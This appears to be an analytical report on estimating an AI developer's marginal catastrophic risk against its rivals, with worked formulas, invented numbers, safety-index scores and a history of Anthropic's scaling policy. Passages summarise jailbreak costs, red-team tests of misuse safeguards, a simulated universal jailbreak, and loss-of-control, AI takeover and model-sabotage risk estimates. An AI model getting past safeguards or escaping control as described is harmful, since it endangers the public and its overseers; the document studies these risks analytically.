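If every developer can cause a catastrophe on its own, and one company's accident doesn't make another's more likely, the chance of at least one is:

risk = 1 − (product of each developer's chance of avoiding an accident)

Anterola and colleagues use the same calculation for an attacker who has several ways into a network and needs only one to work.

Consider a developer with a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident and two rivals with a 5% chance each.

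| Situation | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies operate | 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95) | 11.6% |
| The developer leaves and its rivals don't change | 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) | 9.8% |
| The developer leaves and each rival's risk rises to 6% | 1 − (0.94 × 0.94) | 11.6% |
| A new company with a 5% risk takes its place | 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) | 14.3% |

The developer is much more careful than its rivals in every row, but whether its presence makes the world safer depends on what happens to its work if it leaves. If a new company takes its place, the world becomes more dangerous. If the two rivals serve more customers with the models they already have, their chance of an accident may barely change, and the developer's departure makes the world safer. Overall risk stays the same if the departure raises each rival's risk by about one percentage point.

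Accidents during training and testing may behave this way. A rival that already trains dangerous models wouldn't necessarily run many more risky tests after gaining customers, though it might if it also acquired the developer's chips and researchers.

When the risks are this small, adding them gives nearly the same answer, 12% instead of 11.6%. The assumption that accidents are independent is a more serious problem. The containment failures of 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI suggest that several organisations shared a blind spot.

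If all developers rely on a method that has a 5% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the risk from that flaw is about 5% whether there are two developers or three. Removing one developer, or replacing it with another that uses the same method, hardly reduces that risk. Developers can also learn from each other's accidents, so an early failure at one may make the rest safer.

### When nobody's measures are good enough

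A bridge that reaches 80% of the way across a river is no more use to a driver than one that reaches 40%. Some safety measures may be similar. If a problem requires a certain standard of protection and both companies fall short, the difference between them has no effect on the outcome:

value of the practice gap = chance that the developer's measures work and the replacement's fail

The next table gives three invented views of how difficult it is to keep a very capable AI system under control.

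| View of the problem | Both companies' measures work | Only the developer's work | Neither company's work | Developer's risk | Replacement's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 90% | 2% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Moderately hard | 50% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Very hard | 10% | 2% | 88% | 88% | 90% |

Each company's practices are the same in every row. The gap between the two companies' practices changes the risk by ten percentage points if the problem is moderately hard, but by only two if it is fairly easy or very hard. People who agree about the companies can therefore disagree about how much the gap affects risk, because they disagree about how hard the problem is.

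The first and last rows have the same two-point difference but different implications for the replacement argument. Suppose that others would take over 80% of the developer's work, and that risk falls in proportion to the amount of work. If the problem is fairly easy, the replacement's risk is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, the same as the developer's. If it is very hard, the replacement's risk is 0.8 × 90 = 72 points, compared with the developer's 88. When no developer has effective measures, risk depends far more on the amount of work done than on who does it.

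Loss of control could be a problem of this kind. Even the leading companies earned no more than a D+ for existential safety on the AI Safety Index, and the gap between a D+ and an F may have little effect on whether a company can control a system much more capable than today's.

How much better security reduces the risk of theft probably depends on the thief. Anthropic's written security measures are far better than xAI's, and if its practice matches them, Anthropic might stop a criminal gang that xAI would not. A determined government agency might defeat both companies, in which case Anthropic's better security would not reduce the risk from that agency.

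A strict pass mark is too pessimistic in one respect, because measures that fall short of it can still give a warning. A company that can't control a dangerous system might notice the danger and stop training. This helps only if the company would stop, and several leading developers have weakened their promises to do so.

### Models that connect safeguards to harm

Researchers have begun to build models that estimate harm directly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls existing attempts "nascent and diverse". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes a critical need for models that trace each step from what an AI system can do to the damage that results.

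The most useful of these for measuring a gap in safeguards is by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their model treats safeguards as a cost in time. It has five main steps:

1. Experts estimate how many inexperienced people will attempt an attack each year, how long each is willing to spend on it, and how much damage a success would cause.
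2. They estimate the chance of success for each amount of time spent, first without the AI assistant and then with an assistant that has no safeguards.
3. A red team tries to get past the real safeguards and records how long it takes to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests.
4. The developer adds that time to the time an attacker would need with the unprotected assistant.
5. The developer recalculates the expected damage and subtracts the damage expected without the assistant. The result is the risk that the assistant adds.

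As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 people attempt an attack and that anyone who persists long enough succeeds.

| Situation | Time needed | People who persist that long | Successes added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 weeks | 10 | None |
| Assistant with no safeguards | 20 weeks | 40 | 30 |
| Weak safeguards add 5 weeks | 25 weeks | 34 | 24 |
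| Strong safeguards add 25 weeks | 45 weeks | 12 | 2 |

The strong safeguards take five times as long to defeat as the weak ones and leave one twelfth as much added risk. If defeating them took another five weeks, the assistant would save attackers no time and add no risk. The relationship between the strength of safeguards and risk is therefore far from linear, and it depends on how patient attackers are.

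The result also depends on the starting point. Step 5 compares the assistant with a world where it isn't available, and that world may already contain other companies' models. If a weakly protected rival already allows 34 people to succeed, an equally capable assistant with strong safeguards adds no successes, because attackers will use the rival, as in the weakest-model problem described earlier.

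FAR.AI's results don't fit directly into this model, because they measure money and not time. But the model defines an inexperienced attacker as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, and the difference between $58 and $278 is trivial for most such people. Some could even afford the lower bound of $14,000 for Claude and GPT, although finding a jailbreak would use up much of their money.

The model also shows why a developer's speed of response is part of its safety practice. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all of an assistant's safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level because attackers needed time to complete their attacks. A company that fixed the problem within a month would stay below that level, while one that took six months would not. Even a month would be too slow for an attack that takes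 only days. Clymer and colleagues call their work a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so its structure is more useful than any number it produces.

#### Putting a price on cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues estimate harm in dollars. They multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack, then compare the totals with and without AI. They also include a factor for how easily attackers can use the model. It is 1 if anyone can reach the model through a public API (a connection that lets other software use it) and lower if the developer restricts access.

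Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion in additional harm a year. Keeping that harm below $1 billion a year would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them. They chose $1 billion because SB 53 and the RAISE Act use that amount in their definitions of catastrophic risk, though the laws apply it to a single incident rather than a yearly total.

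This makes it possible to compare two companies that offer equally capable models. If a developer cuts attackers' access to 1.5% and its replacement cuts it to 15%, the expected harm is about $1 billion a year from the developer and $10 billion from the replacement. If they cut it to 50% and 60%, the figures are $34 billion and $41 billion. The replacement's expected harm is about 10 times the developer's in the first case but only about 1.2 times in the second, where both companies are far above the benchmark.

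These dollar figures are very uncertain. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), and every result rises or falls in proportion. At the bottom of that range, the additional harm would be about $14 billion and the access target about 7%. The factors for different kinds of access are the researchers' guesses, and nobody has audited whether a real company's restrictions achieve them. The model also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. Anterola and colleagues say they are confident only that public access to such a model would exceed the benchmark.

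They didn't estimate the harm from biological weapons because the evidence was too weak, but they explain why a gap in safeguards might matter less there than it appears. An attacker has to succeed at several stages in a row, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. AI models help most with information. If the practical stages remain very difficult, even a lot of help with information may raise the overall chance only slightly.

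#### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

SaferAI has also published risk models, separately from its ratings. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies four things: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular test problems. For the others, AI systems playing the part of experts made the estimates.

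In seven of the nine cases, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. No single factor caused most of the increase across all the cases. The four factors multiply, so if a replacement's weaker safeguards raised each one by 10%, the expected damage would rise by 46%.

The models don't show whether weaker safeguards would have that effect. They use scores on hacking tests to estimate how harm grows as AI becomes more capable, not how much a developer's protections reduce it. SaferAI has rated companies' safeguards and modelled the harm from AI, but it hasn't linked the ratings to the modelled harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that when companies don't measure risk, nobody can know how much their protections reduce it.

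The estimates also varied widely. For the attack that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI systems' estimate. The groups mostly agreed on the chances of success but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which introduces this kind of model, compares it with WASH-1400, an early American study of the risk of nuclear reactor accidents, and expects the first results to be similarly imperfect. In the discussion of the paper, a reader argued that asking experts directly about the outcome would probably work better than mapping test scores to it. The reply defended the modelling but accepted that loss of control is very different from a nuclear accident. Most of the available evidence on loss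 of control is expert judgement.

### Expert estimates of what better practice achieves

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that very good safety frameworks, implemented effectively, could reduce the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. He reasoned that developers would probably see strong signs of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe, and that realistic rules could then either manage the danger or force a pause. On this view, the rules must classify more than 90% of unsafe systems as unsafe, but they can misclassify some safe ones.

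A critic replied that the outcome depends mostly on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and that the amount of effort people are likely to make will seldom decide it. Even very good frameworks might produce a pause of only a few years, which would be too short if the problem is very hard. The critic first estimated the reduction in risk at about 1.15-fold, then raised it to about 1.25-fold after other participants pointed out that national and international policies can have large effects. This was still far below Christiano's figure.

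If the risk would otherwise be 20%, a tenfold reduction lowers it to 2%, while a 1.25-fold reduction lowers it only to 16%. Christiano thought that high effort could be as much as a thousand times greater than low effort, and that a world which had already paused a huge industry over safety would be willing to make the greater effort. The critic doubted that even a thousand times more effort would often turn failure into success. This is the disagreement over whether the problem is fairly easy, moderately hard or very hard.

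Neither figure estimates the gap between two companies. Christiano said he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, not voluntary action by one developer, and his main worry was that companies wouldn't adopt good frameworks or carry them out properly. The best framework in SaferAI's ratings scored 34%, so no developer can claim his tenfold reduction by pointing to its existing policy.

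Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which demands the most effort, and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, which is closer to what one company might do without much support from its leaders, a small internal team works on the problem with limited computing power.

The risk under Plan E is almost 11 times the risk under Plan A, but that isn't the ratio between a careless company and a careful one. The plans differ in how much support safety work has, and a company doesn't get Plan A's conditions by having a better policy than its rivals. The replacement argument should compare neighbouring plans, such as one where a company has a small safety team and one where it has almost none. Greenblatt thinks people should concentrate on Plans C and D, where companies' staff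 and leaders have a critical role, so he expects practice inside companies to matter.

### Ratings and inspections in other industries

Other industries have enough accidents for researchers to check whether better safety ratings go with less harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, crashes cars in a laboratory and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared the ratings with deaths in road crashes where another vehicle struck the driver's side.

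| Rating | Driver's risk of death compared with a car rated poor |
|---|---|
| Poor | 100% |
| Marginal | 51% |
| Acceptable | 36% |
| Good | 30% |

The rating predicted deaths well, but the steps between grades were unequal. Moving from poor to marginal was associated with a 49-point reduction in relative risk, while moving from acceptable to good was associated with only a six-point reduction. Nobody knows whether AI safety grades work similarly, but if they do, the difference between an F and a D matters much more than the difference between a C and a B.

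The comparison with crash testing supports testing products more than rating documents. The institute's crash tests imitate a particular kind of accident, much as FAR.AI's attacks on models imitate a particular kind of misuse. Judging a company by its safety framework is more like rating a car from its maker's description of the design process. An important difference between misuse and crashes is that an attacker can look for the weakest model, whereas other drivers don't look for the weakest car to hit.

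Inspections have had smaller effects. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4% fall in injury rates, with a plausible range of about 2% to 18%, and a 26% fall in the cost of injuries.

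Random selection makes this strong evidence that the inspections caused the improvement. By contrast, drivers choose their cars, so some of the difference in deaths could reflect who buys which car, even though Teoh and Lund adjusted for factors such as age and vehicle weight.

The Californian inspectors enforced the state's rules and could fine employers who broke them. The Illinois AI audits could be less effective because they hold a company only to its own standards. But AI companies have had little outside inspection, so the first thorough audits might find problems that are easy to fix.

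Both studies measured frequent harms. Nobody can compare AI companies' grades with their records of catastrophe in the same way, and a practice that prevents minor incidents won't necessarily prevent a disaster. The results are still a useful check on how large an effect to assume. A driver in a car rated poor has about 3.3 times the risk of one in a car rated good, while an uninspected workplace has about 1.1 times the injury rate of an inspected one.

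At a filled share of 80%, where the replacement has to be more than 25% riskier, a ratio of 3.3 passes the test easily and a ratio of 1.1 fails it. For a single pathway, a range from 1.1 to about 3 is a reasonable starting assumption if measurements of the safeguards support the gap in practice and attackers can't switch to a weaker model. If they can switch, or if neither company's measures would work, the ratio should be close to 1. A developer that claims its replacement would be ten times as dangerous needs evidence specific to that pathway, because a difference in ratings isn't enough to support the claim.

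## An estimate worked through

Nobody has measured how much one grade on a safety rating reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a calculation has to assume a figure and then test how much the answer depends on it. The simplest assumption is that each point on the AI Safety Index divides a company's risk by the same factor, k. If k is 2, a company that scores one point higher has half the risk for the same amount of work. The replacement's risk is then:

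R_R = R_D × k^gap

The gap is the developer's practice gap in grade points. Putting this into the basic formula gives:

contribution = R_D × (1 − f × k^gap)

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own risk, R_D | 1% | Invented |
| Filled share, f | 80% | Invented |
| Factor per grade point, k | 2 or 1.1 | Invented |
| Practice gap | 0.5 or 1.56 grade points | Calculated from published scores, for a chosen baseline |

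Only the gap is based on data, which come from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 scores for Anthropic and its rivals. The gap is 0.5 if OpenAI and Google DeepMind would replace Anthropic in equal parts, and 1.56 if Anthropic is compared with the mean of all eight other companies.

### Three cases for Anthropic

With a gap of 0.5 and k at 2, the calculation has three steps:

1. The replacement's risk is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times Anthropic's. It would add 1.41 percentage points of risk if it did all of the same work.
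2. It takes over 80% of the work, which adds 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13 points.
3. Anthropic's contribution is 1.00 − 1.13 = −0.13 points, so its presence slightly lowers the total risk.

The table repeats this for the other cases, and adds a fourth for completeness.

| Gap | k | Replacement's risk for all of the work | Risk from the 80% it takes over | Anthropic's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 points | 1.13 points | −0.13 points |
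| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.05 points | 0.84 points | +0.16 points |
| 1.56 | 2 | 2.95 points | 2.36 points | −1.36 points |
| 1.56 | 1.1 | 1.16 points | 0.93 points | +0.07 points |

The scores and the replacement are the same in the first two rows, but Anthropic makes the world safer in one and more dangerous in the other. Anthropic gets ten times as much credit in the third row as in the first, only because the assumed replacement is worse.

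### The break-even value of k

Anthropic's contribution is zero when f × k^gap equals 1. Solving this for k gives:

break-even k = f^(−1/gap)

If the true k is higher than the break-even value, Anthropic's presence reduces risk. At a filled share of 80%, the break-even value is about 1.56 (0.8^(−2)) for a gap of 0.5 and about 1.15 for a gap of 1.56. The next table adds two other filled shares and a gap of 0.79, which comes from a mix of 50% OpenAI, 30% Google and 20% xAI.

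| Gap | 60% filled | 80% filled | 95% filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.78 | 1.56 | 1.11 |
| 0.79 | 1.91 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

A defender of Anthropic who expects OpenAI and Google to take over 60% of its work has to believe that each grade point cuts risk by almost two-thirds. If they would take over 95%, each grade point only has to cut risk by about a tenth.

The car crash ratings that Teoh and Lund studied give a rough sense of scale. A driver's risk of death fell by a factor of 3.3 over the three steps from poor to good, or about 1.5 per step. If k were also 1.5 for AI companies, Anthropic's contribution would be +0.02 points at a gap of 0.5, which is too close to zero for its sign to be meaningful, and −0.51 points at a gap of 1.56. There is no particular reason for a step in a crash rating to match a grade point for an AI company, and the unequal steps in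 the crash ratings suggest that k may not be constant.

### The same calculation for xAI

xAI's gap is −0.70 against the mean of the other eight companies, so the replacement is more careful than xAI. With the same invented inputs:

xAI's contribution = 1 − (0.8 × k^(−0.70))

The contribution is +0.25 points if k is 1.1 and +0.51 points if k is 2. It is positive at any k above 1 because the replacement is then less risky than xAI and does only part of the work. If grades had no connection with risk (k = 1), the contribution would still be +0.20, the risk from the work that nobody takes over. It therefore stays positive even if the index exaggerates differences between companies.

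Assuming a risk of 1% for xAI makes the sign of its contribution easy to compare with Anthropic's, but understates its risk. If Anthropic's risk is 1% and k is 2, the gap of 2.01 between them implies a risk of about 4% for xAI doing the same work. xAI's contribution would then be about +2.0 points.

xAI's best hope is a replacement that scores even lower. If DeepSeek alone took over 80% of its work, the gap would be +0.18 and xAI's presence would reduce risk only if k were above about 3.5. At a filled share of 95%, the break-even value falls to about 1.3, which is much easier to believe. So xAI does have a version of the replacement argument, but it depends on evidence that its users would go to DeepSeek or somewhere similar.

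### Which input matters most

We can test the inputs by starting from the first case for Anthropic (−0.13 points) and changing one at a time.

| Input changed | Range | Anthropic's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | OpenAI alone to xAI alone (gap of 0.38 to 2.01) | −0.04 to −2.22 points |
| Factor per grade point | k of 1.1 to 3 | +0.16 to −0.39 points |
| Filled share | 60% to 95% | +0.15 to −0.34 points |
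| Anthropic's own risk | 0.1% to 5% | −0.01 to −0.66 points |

Changing the baseline affects the result most, but only because k is 2. If k were 1.1, the same change would move the contribution from +0.17 to +0.03 points, and even a replacement made up entirely of Mistral, the lowest-scoring company on the index, would bring it only to about zero.

Of the inputs that can change the sign, k is the least known. Market data and cases such as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic give some evidence about the filled share, and the index at least provides scores for the gap, but estimates of k rest on analogies. Anthropic's own risk is just as poorly known, but it multiplies the whole answer, so it changes how much Anthropic's presence matters, not whether the effect is good or bad.

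Gan's race model is weak evidence that k could be modest. In his illustrative scenario, labs normally use 5% of their computing power for safety, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Forcing every lab to use 25% lowers that probability to 53.6%, so five times as much safety work divides the risk by only 1.4. A common limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4.1%. The share of computing power used for safety isn't the same as a grade, so this is only a reason to take low values of k seriously.

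All three inputs can also vary at once. If k is between 1.1 and 3, the filled share is between 60% and 95%, and Anthropic's gap is between 0.38 (OpenAI alone) and 0.79 (the three-company mix), then Anthropic's contribution is between −1.26 and +0.38 points, so it could be negative or positive. For xAI, with a gap between −0.70 and −1.67 (equal parts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the contribution is between +0.11 and +0.90 points, which is positive across the whole range.

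These ranges leave out I, the developer's effect on its rivals' existing work. If that work carries 4 points of risk, as in the earlier invented example, Anthropic would cancel its 0.13-point benefit by making that work 3.3% riskier.

### If only the first company matters

The calculation so far assumes that risk grows with the amount of work, and that some of the work disappears if Anthropic stops. If only the winner's level of safety matters, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and somebody is bound to be first, the filled share drops out:

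contribution = p × (F_D − F_R) + d

Here p is the developer's chance of being first, F_D is its chance of causing a catastrophe if it is first, and F_R is the same chance for its replacement. The last term, d, is how much the developer's presence raises every company's chance of causing a catastrophe by making them all hurry more.

Suppose Anthropic has a 30% chance of being first and a 3.3% chance of failing if it is, which again makes its own risk about 1 percentage point. With a gap of 0.5, the first part of the formula is −0.41 points if k is 2 and −0.05 points if k is 1.1. Both are negative because, without the filled share, any safety advantage counts in Anthropic's favour, however small.

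The dispute is then about d. At k = 2, Anthropic's presence does harm if it raises the companies' chances of failure by more than 0.41 percentage points, which is an increase of roughly a tenth if those chances average about 4%. In Gan's scenario, going from three labs to two lowers the risk by more than a quarter, though his labs are identical. That reduction comes entirely from slower research, because he assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs.

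In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings forward the date when the first success is expected, and can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. A rival that inherited Anthropic's chips might therefore undo some of the benefit of having fewer competitors.

Some informal arguments use this structure without stating it. In one online discussion, a participant imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of disaster at 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30% if another company does. If Anthropic has a 30% chance of being first, the first part of the formula is 0.3 × (15 − 30) = −4.5 points. The full 15-point reduction, which would halve the risk, applies only if Anthropic is certain to be first. Another participant pointed out that even the smaller reduction requires the other companies not to build the technology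 afterwards.

### Published judgements of the whole difference

Some people have judged a company's overall effect directly, without estimating the separate inputs. Their judgments usually include effects on competition, regulation and the careers of safety researchers, so we can't derive k from them. They are more useful for checking what the calculation leaves out.

The most explicit estimate comes from a forum thread where a participant asked others to score AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent. Scoring per dollar keeps a small company from looking good just because it does less. One reply put an average company at −100 and Anthropic at −75. The commenter thought that a superintelligent AI under Anthropic's control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone, but that Anthropic made things worse on net by adding competition. The commenter also saw a substantial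 chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic was the worst company of all, because its reputation for safety could create false confidence and prevent good regulation.

If an average company took over 80% of Anthropic's work, the formula would put the harm without Anthropic at 80, slightly more than 75. Anthropic would then be a small benefit, which contradicts the commenter's conclusion. The likely reason is that −75 is already a judgement of net influence, including the effect on rivals, so subtracting a replacement from it would adjust for rivals twice.

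Another participant in the thread declined to give numbers because the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude, but said they would all be negative. This person thought Anthropic did more damage than OpenAI, mainly because it gave people who worry about extinction a financial reason to keep quiet and support the race, an effect that no safety rating measures.

Samin also takes an unfavourable view in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, arguing that Anthropic's participation in the race makes everyone die sooner "and with a higher probability". He is judging the company's work on making AI more capable. He accepts that some people there do very useful safety work, but thinks it is useful mostly because it shows that making AI safe is hard. A commenter urged him to separate whether the capabilities work helps humanity survive from whether the company's people care about that survival. The commenter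 strongly believed that they do.

When Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic, he judged the company "net positive in expectation" and wrote that he felt worse about the current AI landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic. He thought an AI company was well placed to do useful things, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He weighed these against Anthropic's part in intensifying the race, speeding up progress and developing risky systems. He gave no figures and was less sure than he would have liked that the net effect was positive. He also acknowledged that a salary and shares from Anthropic could distort his views.

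Two other commenters' views show how much these verdicts depend on the choice of baseline. One asked whether a world with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier would have as much safety testing, cooperation with the UK's AI Security Institute or money for safety research. The gap of 0.5 uses that baseline, and the commenter was still unsure whether Anthropic had done good overall. The other put the chance of catastrophe below 20% if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic built human-level AI first and could stop others from building it, and above 50% if a less cautious company overtook them or they could not stop the rest. On that view, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI changes little, and Anthropic matters mainly if its absence lets a company such as xAI take the lead.

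### Common errors and how they show

Anthropic scores 2.66 and xAI scores 0.65, but calling Anthropic "four times safer" on that basis would treat grades as probabilities. The Future of Life Institute's grading scale sets an F at 0 only by convention. Adding one point to every company's score would change nothing about the companies, but the ratio would fall from 4.1 to 2.2. The gap would stay at 2.01, which is why the calculation uses the gap and needs a separate assumption about k.

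Using the worst rival as the baseline is easiest to spot when a developer names a single company and offers no evidence that its own customers, researchers or chips would go there. If xAI alone replaces Anthropic and k is 2, the contribution is −2.22 points, about 17 times the benefit when OpenAI and Google replace it. The replacement would also have to be four times as dangerous as Anthropic, while evidence from other industries suggests a range of 1.1 to 3. Critics can make the opposite error by always choosing the most careful rival.

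Anyone who argues directly from "our rivals are less careful" to "we reduce risk" is assuming full replacement. If the filled share is 100% and k is above 1, any positive gap makes the contribution negative. With a gap of 0.5 and k at 1.1, assuming full replacement changes Anthropic's contribution from +0.16 to −0.05 points. The assumption is reasonable if only the first company matters, but anyone who relies on it must also estimate how much the developer's presence speeds up the race.

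Counting one rating's evidence twice is harder to notice. Suppose an analyst starts with the gap of 0.5, then raises the replacement's risk by another 20% because SaferAI also finds that its safety framework is weaker. The index score already covers the framework, using SaferAI's own indicators, yet the adjustment raises Anthropic's estimated benefit from 0.13 to 0.36 points. An estimate that becomes larger or more certain when nobody has observed anything new about the companies is a sign of this error. A new test of the replacement's safeguards could justify such an adjustment, if the analyst hadn't already used that test to choose k.

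## What the comparison can justify

Developers already act on comparisons with their rivals, even though nobody can reliably estimate a developer's marginal risk. Several have written rules whose strictness can change with a competitor's conduct. Anthropic's rules have changed the most visibly.

### How Anthropic's policy came to depend on its rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, allowed competitors to affect the company's precautions in only one narrow case. Williams and Freund quote the exception, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it.

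The second version, in October 2024, covered much more ordinary situations. Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised to also press the US government for regulation in that case.

Until 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable, which implied it would pause if they didn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this language and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but it now lists security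 strong enough to stop theft by governments only as a recommendation for the industry.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the weaker protections then apply by default.

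The policy sets out three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do:

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay its own such model until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is under control, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it does |
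| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better protection at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the situation in the replacement argument, where some rivals are careful and at least one is not. One careless rival with a highly capable model is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the middle row. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence saying that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and this sentence is still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

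The promises to delay probably don't apply yet. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models met neither condition.

Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish extra analysis if it decides that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is lower. The analysis must compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the decision. Williams and Freund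 describe this approval as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but the policy requires it only when the comparison plays a major role.

### Karnofsky's reasons and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. His main reason was that safety frameworks were supposed to lead to regulation that bound everyone, and he no longer thought sufficient regulation was likely. Without it, a developer that paused alone would fall behind. He also argued that no company can currently meet some of the strongest security standards.

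He also gave a reason unrelated to rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive protections or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to find that its models had not crossed it.

Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that some people had made career decisions on that basis. They argued that a company has not made a real commitment if it can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected large changes and had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Before the change, he had also argued publicly that such commitments could include escape clauses for competition with less careful developers.

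Other critics attacked the political argument, saying that Karnofsky treated the lack of support for a slowdown as a fact Anthropic had to work around, even though a leading developer can affect that support. If Anthropic's leaders said publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, they argued, governments might take the idea more seriously. Defenders of version 3.0 answered that its reports and recommendations are meant to encourage outside auditing and legislation.

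Williams and Freund ended up mildly in favour of the change. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. Using the old escape clause would also have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. But they also saw a loss, because a company that stops work at great cost sends a signal that governments and rivals might act on. Publishing a document that calls the risk unacceptable and then going ahead would not have the same effect.

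### What the Risk Reports do with marginal risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new policy. It uses "marginal risk" in the usual sense but defines "absolute risk" as the industry-wide risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

This unusual definition amounts to asking what would happen if every developer did the same. That is a useful check on any developer, but the answer will be too optimistic if other developers are less careful, which is a premise of the replacement argument.

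Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage by its models, automated research, and known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low", but described the sabotage and known-weapons risks as "not negligible". It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because continuing that work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

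This conclusion depends on the risks being low rather than on rivals being worse. The rules on marginal risk apply only when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, so with ratings like these, it doesn't have to publish the extra analysis. The new policy may create a milder version of the incentive that worried Karnofsky.

At least one of the February ratings was open to question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, whose evaluators also had access to unpublished material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The review did not conclude that the risk was high.

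Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the report in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report*. As before, Anthropic covered both absolute and marginal risk and concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test.

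In the August document, Anthropic listed the benefits of having a company like itself at the frontier, such as its support for safety laws and its refusal to allow mass surveillance. Mowshowitz sums up this defence as "You should see the other guy." But Anthropic also described ways it speeds up AI development elsewhere. Other developers train on its models' answers and use Claude in their research, its ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the industry. These effects, which Anthropic did not quantify, belong in the term I, the change a developer makes to the risk from its rivals' work.

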